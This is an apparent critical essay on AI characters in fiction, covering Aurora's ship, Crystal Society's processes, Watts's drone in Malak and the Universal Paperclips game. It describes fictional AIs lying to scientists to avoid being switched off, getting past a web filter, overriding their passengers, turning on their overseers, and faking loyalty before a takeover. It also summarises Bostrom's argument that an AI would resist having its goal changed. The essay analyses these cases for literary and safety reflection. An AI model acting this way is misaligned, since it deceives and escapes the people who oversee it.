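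The ship has cameras and microphones nearly everywhere but no access to the passengers' thoughts, which makes their feelings harder for it to know. Robinson told Cokinos, in *On Recreating Earth*, that he usually writes in the "free indirect" style, in which a third-person narrator borrows a character's thoughts and turns of phrase. Having the ship narrate forced him toward a "camera eye", so readers have to imagine the characters' inner lives from indirect evidence. When the passengers watch the first landings on Aurora, the moon they have come to settle, the ship reports their median heart rate as 110 beats a minute.

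### From "ship" to "we"

Early on, the ship mostly avoids pronouns. When Devi says that her experiment in storytelling isn't working, it replies, "Expressions of regret," naming the kind of remark a person would make instead of making it. Devi dies before the landing. In a passage quoted by Strange Horizons, the ship recalls their talks and says, with heavy hedging, "One could perhaps assert, as corollary: ship loved her."

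The settlement fails when something in the moon's environment infects and kills the settlers. The passengers then fight over whether to try elsewhere in the Tau Ceti system or go back to Earth, and the ship narrates its response: "Ship decided to intervene. Which is to say, ipso facto, We intervened." It locks the doors between the landscapes and puts out fires with artificial rain. When some passengers ask what gives it the right, it answers in a thousand voices, just below the volume that causes pain, "WE ARE THE RULE OF LAW." The ship switches from "Ship" to "We" when it intervenes, which fits its idea that it learns what it is by acting.

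Readers have only the ship's word for how well it used this power. The ship had also hidden from its passengers that a second ship set out with theirs and was destroyed in the 68th year. The Mumpsimus' *Aurora by Kim Stanley Robinson* (2015) finds an implicit message in the novel to trust the AI as "your friend and savior." The ship probably deserves that trust within the story, but readers are judging it by its own account.

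The passengers split, and those who choose to return to Earth run short of food and go into hibernation. With almost nobody awake to describe, the ship writes increasingly about itself. Christgau singles out this 84-page section, titled "The Hard Problem," after philosophers' name for the question of why physical processes in a brain come with experience. The ship applies the phrase to the difficulty of slowing down, then to consciousness, and finally to meaning.

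By now the ship's prose is full of idioms, including "pie in the sky," which it considers a mysterious metaphor. It believes "close but no cigar" alliterates. "Close" and "cigar" begin with the same letter but not the same sound, and Christgau suspects the ship has never heard anyone say "cigar." The way it expresses regret has also changed. After a violent stretch of braking kills fifteen sleepers, it writes, "Still: regret. A grim business." When seven more die, it hopes they weren't dreaming at the time, and adds, "So sorry; so sorry."

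Near the end the ship says, "We think now that love is a kind of giving of attention." It credits Devi with giving it attention after years in which nobody noticed it. This partly solves its first problem as a writer, which was that it needed a rule for choosing what to attend to among far too many things. It ends up attending to the people it cares for. Robinson told Cokinos that the ship had to analyze love and other emotions to work out what its instruction to keep a narrative meant.

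### Does the telling make a self?

The ship concludes that its self is only the narrative, "a self that is these sentences," though it calls this conclusion "preliminary and perhaps arbitrary." It adds, "We tell their story, and thereby come to what consciousness we have," and ends with a pun on Descartes, "Scribble ergo sum." Clarke reads the novel in roughly the same way, arguing that the ship has to construct a sense of self in order to narrate at all, and does so by taking part in the social life of the people aboard. Fantasy Literature's *Aurora by Kim Stanley Robinson* calls the book a coming-of-age story for both the ship and Freya.

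A more skeptical reader can attribute the same sentences to the novels the ship read. Devi had it read them to learn how narrators behave, and it began to behave like a narrator. Its idioms are secondhand, including the mistake about the cigar. Regret appears first as a label and later as a well-made sentence, as one would expect of a diligent student of fiction whether or not it felt anything. The ship itself speaks of a "pretense of self," and explains its preference for "we" by saying that "subroutines pretend the I." Each subroutine is a part of the program that does one job, and none of them is the whole ship.

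The ship's devotion to its passengers fits both readings. It spends years on calculations to keep them alive, but that was already its job before it learned to narrate.

Clarke also quotes a line from the ship that weakens the ship's own theory: "We are bigger, more complex, more accomplished than our narrative is." If the self were only the sentences, there would be no larger "we" to make the comparison. One could reply that the machine is larger than the story but the self is not. Yet before the machine had learned to tell a story, something in it understood Devi's order and asked how it would know if it was succeeding. Narration seems at most to have reorganized a mind that was already partly there.

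The skeptical reading has its own problem if people also get their selves by learning to talk about themselves, which would fit Humann's argument in *A tale told by a machine*. Having a self might then mean only having learned the conventions. It still wouldn't follow that the ship feels anything. A system could learn to describe itself consistently, including a history and people it calls dear, without experiencing anything. The same doubt applies to language models that write as "I." *Aurora* makes a fairly good case that storytelling can give a machine a self in this thin sense, but its only evidence of feeling is the ship's testimony, in a style the ship learned from books. Robinson doesn't settle the matter outside the novel either. He described the ship to Cokinos as a narrator that "doubted it had a consciousness at all," and told Lewin that he had never believed in artificial intelligence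 and still mostly didn't.

### The chapter the ship doesn't tell

The ship returns too fast to stop because the laser that should have slowed it starts late. It spends twelve years swinging around the sun and the giant planets to lose speed, drops the surviving passengers off at Earth, and is lost on a last risky pass around the sun. The final chapter follows Freya on Earth in ordinary third-person narration.

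The Mumpsimus finds the shift jarring and asks how the ship's account survived. The novel mentions that the computer on the ferry to Earth may have copied the ship's mind, but also that such a copy would differ from the original. Someone evidently saved the ship's sentences, because we are reading them, yet the novel treats the ship as gone. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the self is only the sentences.

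The Mumpsimus proposes that an AI that outlived civilization in about 2050 invented the whole voyage. The last chapter would then be the AI's triumph, the point at which it can "disappear into the narration." The idea would also explain why people in the novel's distant future still wear eyeglasses and talk like Americans of 2015. Robinson gave a simpler account, telling Cokinos that the ship narrates every chapter except the first and the last, so the ending returns to the kind of narrator that opened the book.

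That narrator never says "we," and readers are unlikely to ask whether it has a self. They wonder about the ship largely because it talks about itself, which gives the skeptics some support. But the new narrator can report Freya's feelings directly, which the ship could not. When she finally floats in the sea and remembers her dead, it describes the memory and the squeeze of her heart without having to take her pulse.

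## Crystal Society: a narrator with one unusual goal

Face, the narrator of Max Harms's novel *Crystal Society* (2016), wants to understand human beings and wants every one of them to know and adore it. Unlike the ship in *Aurora*, which has to work out what deserves its attention, Face knows from its first second.

Face is one of several processes that share a robot called Socrates. In 2039, scientists at a university in Rome run them on a crystal computer half a meter long, which seems far beyond anything humans could build. The scientists believe they are raising a single mind. On the podcast 80,000 Hours, Harms described the book as *Inside Out*, the animated film about the emotions in a girl's head, with an android in place of the girl. He said that when he began writing in 2014, people commonly assumed that one AI would get ahead of the others and take over. He wondered what would happen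 if several had to share a body.

Since 2017 Harms has worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, alongside Yudkowsky, on keeping AI systems steerable. He calls his novels rationalist fiction, a genre whose characters reason explicitly and whose plots follow from stated rules. He thinks an author in this genre should choose starting conditions that make the story interesting, then work out realistically what would follow. The motto at the front of *Sociedad* (Harms, 2021), the novel's free Spanish edition, is *Sin milagros*, or "no miracles." Readers can therefore judge the book fairly strictly by whether each process does what its goal would lead it to do.

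### An economy in one body

The processes call one another brother and sister, though Face explains that they have no gender. Each can keep its thoughts private. Face says "obsessed" is far too weak a word for them, because they *are* their goals.

| Process | What it wants for its own sake |
|---|---|
| Dream | To be clever, especially by making connections nobody else has made |
| Vista | To perceive everything, in full detail and from every point of view |
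| Wiki | To know everything, past as much as present |
| Growth | To become stronger in all things |
| Safety | To keep the body and its minds safe |
| Face | To know humans, and to have all of them know and esteem it |

Goodreads reviewers of *Crystal Society* also mention Heart, which generally sides with people, and a silent process that stops the others from joining together to delete an unpopular sibling.

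The processes remained separate and developed an economy with a currency called strength. Dr. Sadiq Naresh, one of the scientists, had expected them to merge into one self, as the two halves of a brain do, because they are closely connected and share one body. A process spends strength to make the body speak or move, or to block what another process is about to say. Overruling the others takes a lot of strength, which gradually passes to the processes that were overruled. Strength also flows automatically to any process that helps another toward its goal, which Face compares to gratitude. Processes can also give strength away, trade it for information or borrow it.

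The system works roughly like a running auction in which the winner compensates the losers. A process can save its strength for the moments it cares about most, and over time each gets an about equal share of control over the body at the times that matter to it. The system reminded one Goodreads reviewer of theories of mental fatigue in which effort draws on a limited supply.

Face is created in response to an emergency. Dr. Mira Gallo, who leads the ethics team, wants to disconnect the robot after it asks Naresh whether he is going to kill one of its processes. Growth persuades the others that they need a sibling who understands people. Face's goal is therefore final for Face but instrumental for the siblings who assigned it.

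They also give it some starting strength, which it soon begins to lose. Face can reason from the start, but it can't make sense of the light and color from the robot's cameras, or even tell eyes from mouths. Vista offers to be its guide, and Face feels strength drain away with each lesson. It realizes that Vista doesn't care about it at all. Vista is helping because Face may be able to save them all, and because it wants strength in return.

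### Wanting regard without affection

Face wants people to love it, fear it and hold it sacred, and to think about it as often as it thinks about them. Plenty of people have wanted much the same, but in a person this wish competes with others, such as the wish to stay alive. Face has to derive everything else from its one goal. When its siblings show it what death is, it sees nothing in death itself to avoid. It decides that dying is unacceptable because a dead Face couldn't know anybody, and people would forget it. It would be content to be dead if it could still know people and be known by them.

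Someone who is fond of a friend usually wants the friend to do well, even if the friend never learns who helped. Face's goal gives it good reasons to listen, flatter and apologize, but little reason to help anonymously and no obvious reason to prefer an old friend to two new admirers.

The second chapter has an apology of this kind, about five hours after Face's creation. In a conference room full of scientists, a programmer called Marco greets the robot, which returns the greeting and calls him "human." He is puzzled because he taught it to play soccer only the week before. Wiki starts to reply, intending to tell him that the siblings deleted his soccer program because it was useless, and that they don't remember his face because he isn't important.

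Face spends strength to block the words. Wiki objects that both statements are true and would discourage Marco from wasting their time. Face explains that Marco would conclude they don't care about him, and Wiki points out that this is also true. Wiki adds that Marco has little power among the humans, so even Face should care about him less than about the others. Face replies that showing concern will make Marco think highly of them. Wiki gives way, but warns that it will hold Face responsible if they ever have to play soccer again. The robot then apologizes to Marco and says that it remembers their game but sometimes has trouble recognizing faces.

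A kind person might have told Marco the same lie, so Face's motive shows in the argument with Wiki rather than in the apology alone. Face never mentions that the truth would hurt Marco, only that it would lower his opinion of them. If he were certain to forget the conversation, Face would have little reason to step in, whereas a person who liked him would still want to spare him the insult. A person might also regret deleting the program and think about restoring it, which doesn't occur to Face. Face isn't quite a social climber either. A climber might have snubbed a junior programmer in a room full of senior scientists, but Face wants the esteem of all humans, including Marco.

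The lie puts Vista at risk. Marco offers to fetch Dr. Yan to work on the robot's perception, and the scientists have already destroyed one version of Vista for fixating on the wrong details. The new Vista, less than a day old, hurriedly spends strength to have the robot say that Yan fixed the problem yesterday.

The scene also shows that the two halves of Face's goal can conflict. Face wants people both to know it and to esteem it, but Marco now thinks well of a forgetful robot that doesn't exist. For now, Face has a good reason to put esteem first, because scientists who really knew it would probably switch it off.

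Goodreads reviewer David Thomas describes a later episode in which the siblings get past the filter on their web access, and Face creates dozens of profiles on dating apps and hires actors for the voice and video calls. Thomas finds this "kind of monstrous" but thinks Face only wants to help people feel fulfilled. He may be right, but the goal Face states in the first chapter would be enough to explain the profiles, because people in love think about each other constantly and Face wants everyone to think about it that way.

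### Why Face tells the story

Harms gives Face a reason to write a book. In the prologue, Face is already a kind of god, addressing people whose world its sister created to keep them from the truth. It doesn't know whether the story will reach them as a film, a book or a song, which it considers the worst of the three, so it has sent agents to translate its ideas. It urges readers to break free so that they can get to know it. Telling the story serves Face's goal, as does making it clear and appealing. Face apologizes in case the words "hardware" and "software" don't exist in the reader's world. When it recalls its pleasure at learning that scientists were studying it, it says its kind does not feel happiness as people do, but that a human in its place would have been grinning and dancing.

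Golem also adopts a human manner for its audience, but unlike Face, it doesn't need the audience's love. Face's need puts readers in much the same position as Marco. Face admires the lies its siblings tell the scientists and is amazed that humans are so bad at seeing through them, yet it begs readers to believe every word of its story. In the prologue it says that its sister stole 46 human friends from it, and that the separation is a fire on its soul. Face may grieve for them, but it may also have judged that grief would appeal to readers.

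This makes the humanlike voice plausible but hard to criticize, because cold passages fit the design and warm ones fit Face's wish to please. Christopher Galias wrote on Goodreads that some themes seemed too anthropomorphic, "but maybe you can explain that in-universe." One can, but the same explanation would excuse almost any lapse. The siblings' actions are better evidence than Face's descriptions of them, because the actions should follow from the siblings' goals whatever tone Face adopts.

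### Where human drama comes back

Much of the early action does follow from the characters' goals. When Naresh loses his temper with the robot, Vista is fascinated to see his skin change color and hear his voice rise, and wonders whether it can extend the effect. The robot's next remark makes him angrier, which pleases Vista. Vista doesn't care whether this hurts him. The others are just as detached about one another. When the scientists removed the earlier Vista, it begged and fought, but the others only watched, because a rescue was risky and a new Vista would soon replace it.

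When Gallo decides to disconnect them, the siblings shout over one another and seem to panic. The urgency makes sense, since none of them can pursue its goal if it no longer exists, but the shouting seems very human. Dream then talks Gallo out of it with a clever lie. It tells her that self-preservation is a goal, and that her colleagues removed the only process in the robot that had it. In fact Safety is still alive, and the others all want to survive so that they can pursue their own goals. Dream hides this by talking as if only final goals counted.

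The speech earns Dream enormous strength, and Dream soon spends some of it on a grudge. Wiki wants to ask Naresh where the crystal computer came from. Dream thinks asking a question just to get the answer isn't clever. Wiki then challenges Dream, as the creative one, to work out how that one fact could lead to a hundred new patterns. Dream can't refuse without failing at its own specialty, so it agrees to ask. It then puts Wiki to sleep for an hour so that Wiki will miss the answer, and threatens to punish anyone who sells Wiki the information.

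Dream's goal of outthinking everyone explains some of this. Losing an argument is a setback, and punishing Wiki might discourage others from setting similar traps. But the revenge takes strength that Dream could have used to be clever. Face calls Dream's attitude irrational, since finding a mistake is the first step toward correcting it. Face also says that Dream did not exactly feel anger, though most readers will recognize wounded pride.

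One Goodreads reviewer asks why Wiki dislikes lying, since wanting to know things is no reason to tell others the truth. With Marco, at least, Wiki has a practical reason to be honest, because it saves time. The same reviewer wonders why the siblings made Face a permanent equal instead of a temporary helper, and why they limited its interest to humans when aliens also exist. They created Face in a great hurry, which may be enough to explain both choices.

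Another reader, Ajam, stopped about a sixth of the way through, calling the book an "Inside Out knockoff." He objected that explaining a mind as a collection of smaller minds leaves the original problem unsolved. Harms anticipated this objection in a scene where Dream tells the scientists that the robot's thoughts were like a pack of dogs with several handlers calling them in different directions, and that the robot has now appointed a head handler. Face notices that this moves the problem into the head handler's mind. Naresh accepts the story anyway, and Face suspects that he imagines the handler as a unified mind because his own feels that way. Yudkowsky described this habit of assuming other minds are like our own in "Humans in Funny Suits." Readers can do the same with Face by picturing a small person inside the robot who wants to be popular.

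Several reviewers much prefer the first half of the book. One enjoyed watching "essentially sociopathic subagents" cooperate out of self-interest, but found that the second half turns to the robot's schemes in the outside world and becomes more like other science fiction. This reviewer also complains that the scientists fail to notice the robot's first contact with that world, "acting like idiots just for the sake of the plot," which would be a serious flaw in rationalist fiction.

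In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Fiction* (2025), Harms complains that in most recent stories the AI at best "acts basically like a weird human." Readers disagree about how far his own novel avoids this. Hadas Sloin, a neuroscientist reviewing it on Goodreads, finds the processes "foreign enough to be believable AI's" but still easy to identify with. Another reviewer suspects that they are too relatable to be realistic. Yudkowsky, in a remark 80,000 Hours quoted to Harms, counts the series among "a very tiny subset of AI stories that are not bloody stupid." McCluskey (2025), reviewing Harms's later novel *Red Heart*, finds the newer book more realistic.

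Face may be least realistic in how well it knows what it wants. Harms told 80,000 Hours that developers train real systems until they behave as expected, but mostly can't tell what drives them. A machine built that way might not know its own goal either. If it wrote a memoir, it might have to infer that goal from its behavior, as the ship in *Aurora* does.

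## Malak: a drone with no inner life

Peter Watts's 2010 short story *Malak* begins, "It is smart but not awake." The line describes an armed drone that has goals but couldn't tell anyone what they are. Face, by contrast, knew what it wanted from its first second and wrote a book about it. The drone has no language beyond its own electronics, and it doesn't know that the word on its fuselage, Azrael, is its name.

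Watts had already imagined aliens with intelligence but no conscious experience in his novel *Blindsight* (2006). In *Malak* he tries to tell a whole story from the point of view of such a mind. The third-person narration is mostly limited to what the sensors and software of the drone, Azrael, register on patrol over Afghanistan.

### Counting the biothermals

Azrael notes, counts, scans and logs. A typical sentence is "Azrael factors, files, forgets." People are "biothermals," and the drone sorts them by color into friendly Green, neutral Blue and hostile Red. It can act on a color without knowing what seeing one feels like. It classes any biothermal less than 120 centimeters long as a vulnerable neutral. Seven other biothermals lie inside a structure with a medical insignia on its roof. Readers will recognize children and hospital patients, as they recognized a person in the flood log's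 heat source at 37 degrees.

Human speech reaches the drone Azrael as noise, so Watts prints it as strings of run-together syllables. Readers can sound out "akillerwithaconshunce" and learn what the technicians hope their new software will produce, but Azrael never finds out.

The narrator also says outright that Azrael gets no thrill from the chase and never grows impatient. A machine that had never had such feelings could hardly report their absence, so these sentences must come from someone who knows more than the drone. Watts steps outside the drone's point of view again when the narrator mentions arguments at the United Nations that Azrael could not grasp.

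When the story came out, Tilton (2010) wrote in *Lois Tilton reviews Short Fiction, early December* that one might describe the plot as a robot developing a conscience, but that Watts avoids such language in favor of more machine-like terms.

### How the sums change

The new software now counts civilian deaths by subtracting points for each Blue that dies. Before every attack, Azrael compares the expected loss of points with the value of its targets. The comparison resembles the law of war's proportionality rule. As Schotland explains in *Out of the Loop*, the rule requires combatants to weigh the expected loss of civilian life against the expected military advantage, to avoid excessive losses.

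On the first mission, the expected harm outweighs the value of the targets, but Azrael attacks anyway because the software is still being tested and can't stop an attack. Azrael and three other drones pool their results until their predictions come within 18 percent of the deaths they observe. Azrael is then allowed to call off attacks, and first does so when the target is an armored vehicle next to a medical tent. Its base, called Heaven, overrides the decision, and Azrael returns to attack.

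Heaven lets some of the drone's later refusals stand, but it never overrules a decision to attack. Schotland describes weapons that act on their own while a human "on the loop" can step in, and warns that the human may trust the machine too much. Watts's commanders have the opposite fault, because they trust the drone whenever it decides to attack and correct it only when it holds back.

Azrael's learning software links failed missions to a sound. Uninjured people make complicated noises that average 197 hertz, while the wounded make simpler ones that peak near 3,000. The simpler noises tend to accompany high civilian losses, and the drone gradually starts acting to avoid that sound. When Azrael burns out a cave from which someone has been hacking other drones, some of the figures that stagger from the fire are children making the sound. The software already counts casualties like these as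 dead, so killing them sooner does not raise the death count, and Azrael makes one more pass, which stops the sound.

In the last battle, nearly all of the two or three hundred civilians in the area die. With half its diagnostics offline, Azrael cycles through its rules. One rule reclassifies anything that attacks six or more Blues as Red. Azrael can't distinguish attacking from causing an attack, or either from overriding a refusal, so it classifies the people who overrode it as hostile. It flies home lower than any altitude at which it has received an override, and in the closing lines it opens its bay to release a small nuclear bomb.

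A simple invented scoring system can produce the same turn. Suppose a drone gains 10 points for each Red it kills, and loses 3 for each Blue and 50 for each Green. It calls off any attack with a negative total unless an operator overrides it. Anyone who causes an attack on six or more Blues becomes Red, along with everyone else in the same building.

| Possible attack | Points gained | Points lost | Total |
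|---|---|---|---|
| Two Red fighters near eight Blue civilians | 20 | 24 | −4 |
| The drone's own base, with 40 Green staff | 0 | 2,000 | −2,000 |
| The same base after its staff turn Red | 400 | 0 | +400 |

The drone calls off the first attack because the total is −4. An operator overrides it and eight civilians die. Eight is more than six, so the operator turns Red, and so do the 39 other people in the building. Attacking the base is now worth 400 points. Nobody has changed the point values, and the drone is no more hostile to the operator than it was to the two fighters. The operator would still be Green if the programmers had written "fires on" instead of "causes."

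Taken literally, the rule should also make the drone Red, since it did the firing. Azrael has killed far more than six civilians by the end of the story, yet it never turns itself Red. Watts doesn't explain this, but it suits a machine that would not recognize itself in a mirror. Azrael sorts the things its sensors detect, and it may not be one of them.

Watts also leaves it unclear whether the final step is a deduction or a fault. After the battle, Azrael hears cries that nobody is making, and much earlier, the Greens around it changed color for an instant as it shut down. Either way, readers can follow how Azrael gets from the rules to the bomb without assuming that it feels anything.

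### Mercy, conscience and other words for it

Many readers assume the drone, Azrael, has an inner life anyway. In a review of Jonathan Strahan's anthology *Engineering Infinity*, which first published the story, Waters says the upgrade gives Azrael "a kind of rudimentary consciousness and self-awareness." On the story's first page and again near the end, Watts says Azrael is not self-aware. On the anthology's Goodreads page, Fiona Knight describes drones learning the shades of gray in morality, and Peter Tillman says the drone is "sort of" developing a conscience. A third reader, Raj, calls it non-sentient.

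The blog post *A few stories by Peter Watts* (2021) describes Azrael almost without giving it a mind. It reduces the drone's goal to a formula, the value of the Red it destroys minus the value of the Blue and Green, and the ending to a three-line deduction. But it adds that "in human terms" the drone is in pain and wants the pain to stop.

Watts does something similar in Lightspeed's *Author Spotlight Peter Watts*. He says Azrael never "rebels" as such, because he wanted to avoid the cliché of an AI that transcends its programming. He then describes it as developing a concept of mercy, "for want of a better word," and in a sense becoming more human.

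The English language is part of the cause. Walton (2024), in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction*, examines words that make Azrael seem to have a mind despite Watts's care. The verb "sees" can mean receiving an image or understanding it. Calling a battle "remorseless" suggests that someone in it could have felt remorse. When Azrael lets a hacker "think it has succeeded," it appears to understand what another mind believes. Walton grants that canceling every such metaphor would have swamped the story with caveats, but concludes that even Watts struggles to keep Azrael non-sentient.

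Some of the slippage looks deliberate, because it increases as the story goes on. Early on, the narrator starts to describe Azrael's reaction to its own first refusal, then says that "surprise" is the wrong word. Later the narrator insists that everything is still math, but allows that it's "not too far off the mark" to say Azrael dislikes the sound of the wounded. After that the narrator makes fewer corrections. Azrael "would give almost anything" for the cries to stop, and on the last page it "fears" that the bomb might not be enough, so readers who find dread in the ending have support in the text. In the final lines "it" becomes "she," with the bomb in her womb.

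### The bullying triangle

*Malak* is therefore a poor test of how readers respond when an author actually leaves the feelings out. Heider and Simmel (1944) ran a better one in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*. They made a silent film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc, all cut from cardboard, move in and around a rectangle. Part of the rectangle's side opens and closes like a door.

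They showed it to 34 undergraduate women and asked them only to write down what happened. Thirty-three described the shapes as living beings, usually people and in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. In one typical account, a man has planned to meet a girl, but she arrives with another man. The men fight, and the first man corners her in a room until the second gets the door open. The couple escape, and the first man smashes the room in a rage.

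Only one woman kept almost entirely to geometry, and even she called the large triangle "He" near the end and had it break through the walls after "finding no opening." So nobody completely avoided the language of persons and purposes. The other 80 of the experiment's 114 participants were told to treat the shapes as people, so their responses are weaker evidence of what viewers do unprompted.

The psychologists had trouble avoiding this language too. In their list of scenes, they write that the triangles fight and the large one wins. They explain that a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated and hard to understand. Watts faced much the same problem with his metaphors.

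They also suggest why viewers do this. The triangles and the disc can start moving on their own, so viewers treat them as the source of what happens. The door moves only when a shape is touching it, and no one took it for a character. A motive then connects movements that would otherwise seem unrelated. The disc's entry into the rectangle has many possible explanations, but with a fight going on outside, most viewers who gave a reason said the disc was hiding.

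Azrael also starts its own movements, and readers have to connect these too. They will find it easier to remember that the drone wants the screaming to stop than to keep a running score of refusals, overrides and strafing runs. To make sense of the action, readers supply the feelings that the prose leaves out, much as players of *Universal Paperclips* supply a motive for the machine they control.

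The motive readers supply can be useful and still be wrong. Readers who assume that Azrael wants the screaming to stop will correctly predict that it finishes off the wounded outside the cave, but those who assume it has a conscience would expect it to try to spare them. On its way to bomb the base, Azrael passes fleeing civilians who are too stunned to cry out. It spares them, at least for a few moments, because they are silent, not because it cares about civilians.

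### Would a drone called Unit 7 seem just?

One might object that Watts practically tells readers what to think. *Malak* is Arabic for "angel," and the drone, Azrael, shares its name with the angel of death. Its base is called Heaven, and a hacked drone is called a heretic. The narrator calls the upgrade an "experimental conscience." The plot is also an old one, in which masters force a servant to do wrong and the servant turns on them. One Goodreads reviewer calls it a classic Frankenstein theme.

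The film partly answers this, since its shapes had no names and the women still saw people. But Heider and Simmel had given it a plot with a fight, a chase and an escape, and less suggestive movements might have produced fewer characters. Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism* compares two almost identical displays of moving circles, only one of which makes the circles seem alive. The 32 newer films in *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, shown to 66 people, have the same limitation, because their makers also designed them to depict social plots.

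Heider and Simmel showed a third group of 44 women the film backward. All but two still described human actions, but their stories varied much more than when the film ran forward. One woman saw Man struggling with Woman, Evil and Fate, while another saw a prisoner escape his executioner. The order of events evidently had a strong influence on which story people told. Its effect on whether they saw people at all is harder to judge, because this group had been told to look for them.

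A reader's impression of justice seems to depend on the plot more than the impression of agency does. In the *Poetics*, Aristotle mentions a statue of Mitys that fell on the person responsible for his death and killed him. Aristotle remarks that such events do not seem to happen by chance, though nobody has to believe that the statue meant to kill him. *Malak* can produce the same impression, because the commanders ordered the killing of civilians and are about to die by the weapon they used. A reader can feel that they deserve it without thinking that Azrael has judged them.

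If Watts had called the drone Unit 7 and the base Site B, and left out the heretics and the womb, readers would lose the comparison to an angel but would probably still see a weapon turning on the people who had misused it. If the same faulty rule had instead turned a distant fishing village Red, Unit 7 would fly just as low and open its bay in the same way, but most readers would call it a malfunction.

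## Universal Paperclips: the player acts as the machine

In *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game that the designer Frank Lantz released in October 2017, the player takes the part of an AI that makes paperclips. The AI can't make even the first one until the player presses a button. The game doesn't explain why anyone should want paperclips, and players have to act on whatever motive they supply. A reader can decide that Watts's drone wants the screaming to stop, but that has no effect on where the drone flies.

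### Bostrom's thought experiment

Lantz took the premise from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagines a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom suggests that well-meaning programmers might create such a machine by making a big mistake when designing its goals.

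It would also resist any attempt to change its goal. If the programmers noticed their mistake and offered to make the machine care about people instead, it would judge the offer by its current goal and refuse, because caring about people would lead it to make fewer paperclips. Bostrom adds that this reasoning may not apply to human beings, whose drives compete and change with circumstances, and who may have no top goal.

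According to LessWrong's reference entry *paperclip maximizer*, the paperclip story was originally about an AI that ends up with a goal nobody gave it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky discussed the idea in about 2003. In the version the entry treats as the original, people give the AI a goal other than making paperclips, but its internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary to humans. Sable's goals in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are likewise chosen by nobody. People often read the paperclip story instead as a warning about careless instructions, and Bostrom's paper, in which the programmers make a mistake, fits that reading at least as well.

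Bostrom warns that treating a superintelligence as humanlike leads to many misconceptions. He says its inner life, if it has one, may be quite different from ours. A paperclip maximizer's goal is nothing like a human one, but anyone can follow its reasoning, because most of what it does is a way of getting more paperclips.

### From one clip to thirty septendecillion

Lantz's opening screen shows a count of zero and a button marked "Make Paperclip." Each press turns one inch of wire into one clip. The player sells the clips, at first for 25 cents each, and buys more wire with the money. According to the Universal Paperclips Wiki, a guide for players, once sales have brought in $5 the player can buy an AutoClipper, which makes clips without clicking. Schmalzer (2019), in *The Ontology of Incremental Games*, puts the threshold at a hundred clicks. Both may describe the same moment, since a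 player can easily make a hundred clips before enough of them have sold.

At 2,000 clips, the AI can start to modify itself within the limits of its supervisors' trust. The player uses each point of trust to add a processor or memory. Processors make the AI calculate faster, which produces "operations," and memory lets it store more of them for use on new projects. The AI earns more trust at 3,000 clips, then at 5,000, 8,000 and 13,000. Each threshold is the sum of the two before it, so the gaps keep growing, and the player has to find other ways to win people's trust.

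| What the AI does | Trust it earns |
|---|---|
| Cures male pattern baldness | 20 |
| Solves global warming | 15 |
| Brings about world peace | 12 |
| Cures cancer | 10 |
| Works out what humanity would ultimately want | 1 |
| Gives its supervisors $500,000 | 1 |

Lantz gave the project for working out what humanity would want the name Coherent Extrapolated Volition, after Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. In the game, the project earns one point, the same as a bribe, and mainly serves to unlock the four larger rewards. In PCGamesInsider.biz's *Going where no clicker game has gone before*, Lantz says he knew from the beginning that the AI would do amazing things to prove its loyalty and then "throw all of it under the bus" at the first opportunity.

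At 100 trust, the player can release the HypnoDrones, labeled "autonomous aerial brand ambassadors." The game then displays a message that all of Earth's resources are available for making clips.

Money and trust no longer matter after that. The player has 6 octillion (6 × 10^27) grams of "available matter" to use up, which is close to the mass of the Earth. Harvester drones collect the matter, wire drones turn it into wire, and factories turn the wire into clips, while the player builds solar farms to power them.

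The player also spends clips on this machinery, because the AI has learned to build its equipment out of them. Clips, the AI's final goal, have also become its main instrumental resource. 50 Years of Text Games' *2017* reproduces a screen on which the AI has made 97.7 quadrillion clips but has only 16.8 quadrillion left, because it has used most of them to make more.

When no matter is left, the player can use 5 octillion clips, 120,000 operations and 10 million megawatt-seconds of stored energy to leave Earth. The AI then launches probes that copy themselves. The player divides a limited number of points among the probes' abilities, such as exploring, replicating and surviving hazards. Lantz calls these points trust too, and Vice notes that the AI is now in the position its supervisors once held.

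More trust makes the probes more capable, but it also increases "value drift," in which some of them stop caring about paperclips. Once there are a million Drifters, the player can arm the loyal probes against them. On a later screen shown in 50 Years of Text Games, the player has launched 2,385 probes, which have had 77.6 octillion descendants. About one in 13 of these has drifted, and the probes have explored less than 0.01 percent of the universe.

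The count can finally reach 30 septendecillion clips, a three followed by 55 zeros, when no matter remains anywhere.

### What the screen leaves out

The player sees nearly all of this as numbers and short labels. Schmalzer compares the screen to the one in *Lemonade Stand*, a 1979 game about running a child's lemonade stall, where the numbers only give the player information. He argues that the numbers in *Universal Paperclips* also represent the computer's picture of the world, which contains only what helps it make paperclips. The display therefore determines the focalization, as it did in the game version of the flood story.

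In the first stage, people appear mainly as a percentage labeled "Public Demand." In Rock Paper Shotgun's *Paperclips is a scary clicker game about an ambitious AI*, the reviewer bought an upgrade that influences consumers with "neuro-resonant frequencies" and saw demand rise to 886 percent. He or she couldn't tell what this meant for the world at large and concluded, "I am just a computer." Vice imagines demand at 30,000 percent and wonders whether people then live in paperclip houses and practice paperclip religions.

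Readers could recognize a person from the heat source in the flood log, even though the controller did not. They can learn much less from public demand. A buyer who needs paperclips and a buyer under hypnosis add to the figure in the same way, because the difference doesn't affect sales.

Once the player releases the HypnoDrones, the AI has no more use for customers or supervisors, and the screen stops showing anything about people. Schmalzer says it is unclear what happens to humanity. 50 Years of Text Games quotes a reviewer who drew the likely conclusion that human bodies, like paperclips, are made of matter. If so, the figure for available matter now includes people. Everyone alive weighs roughly 400 trillion grams. At the rate on the first of the two screens above, 4.8 quadrillion grams a second, the harvester drones would harvest that much in less than a tenth of a second, and the figure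 for available matter would not visibly change.

Unlike Azrael, which lost points for dead civilians, Lantz's AI loses nothing when people die, so it has no reason to count them. 50 Years of Text Games prints a piece of the program that adds a processor and includes a variable called "humanFlag." When the variable is zero, the program uses gifts from the drone swarm to add the processor, so in this piece of code the existence of people affects only how the AI obtains its hardware.

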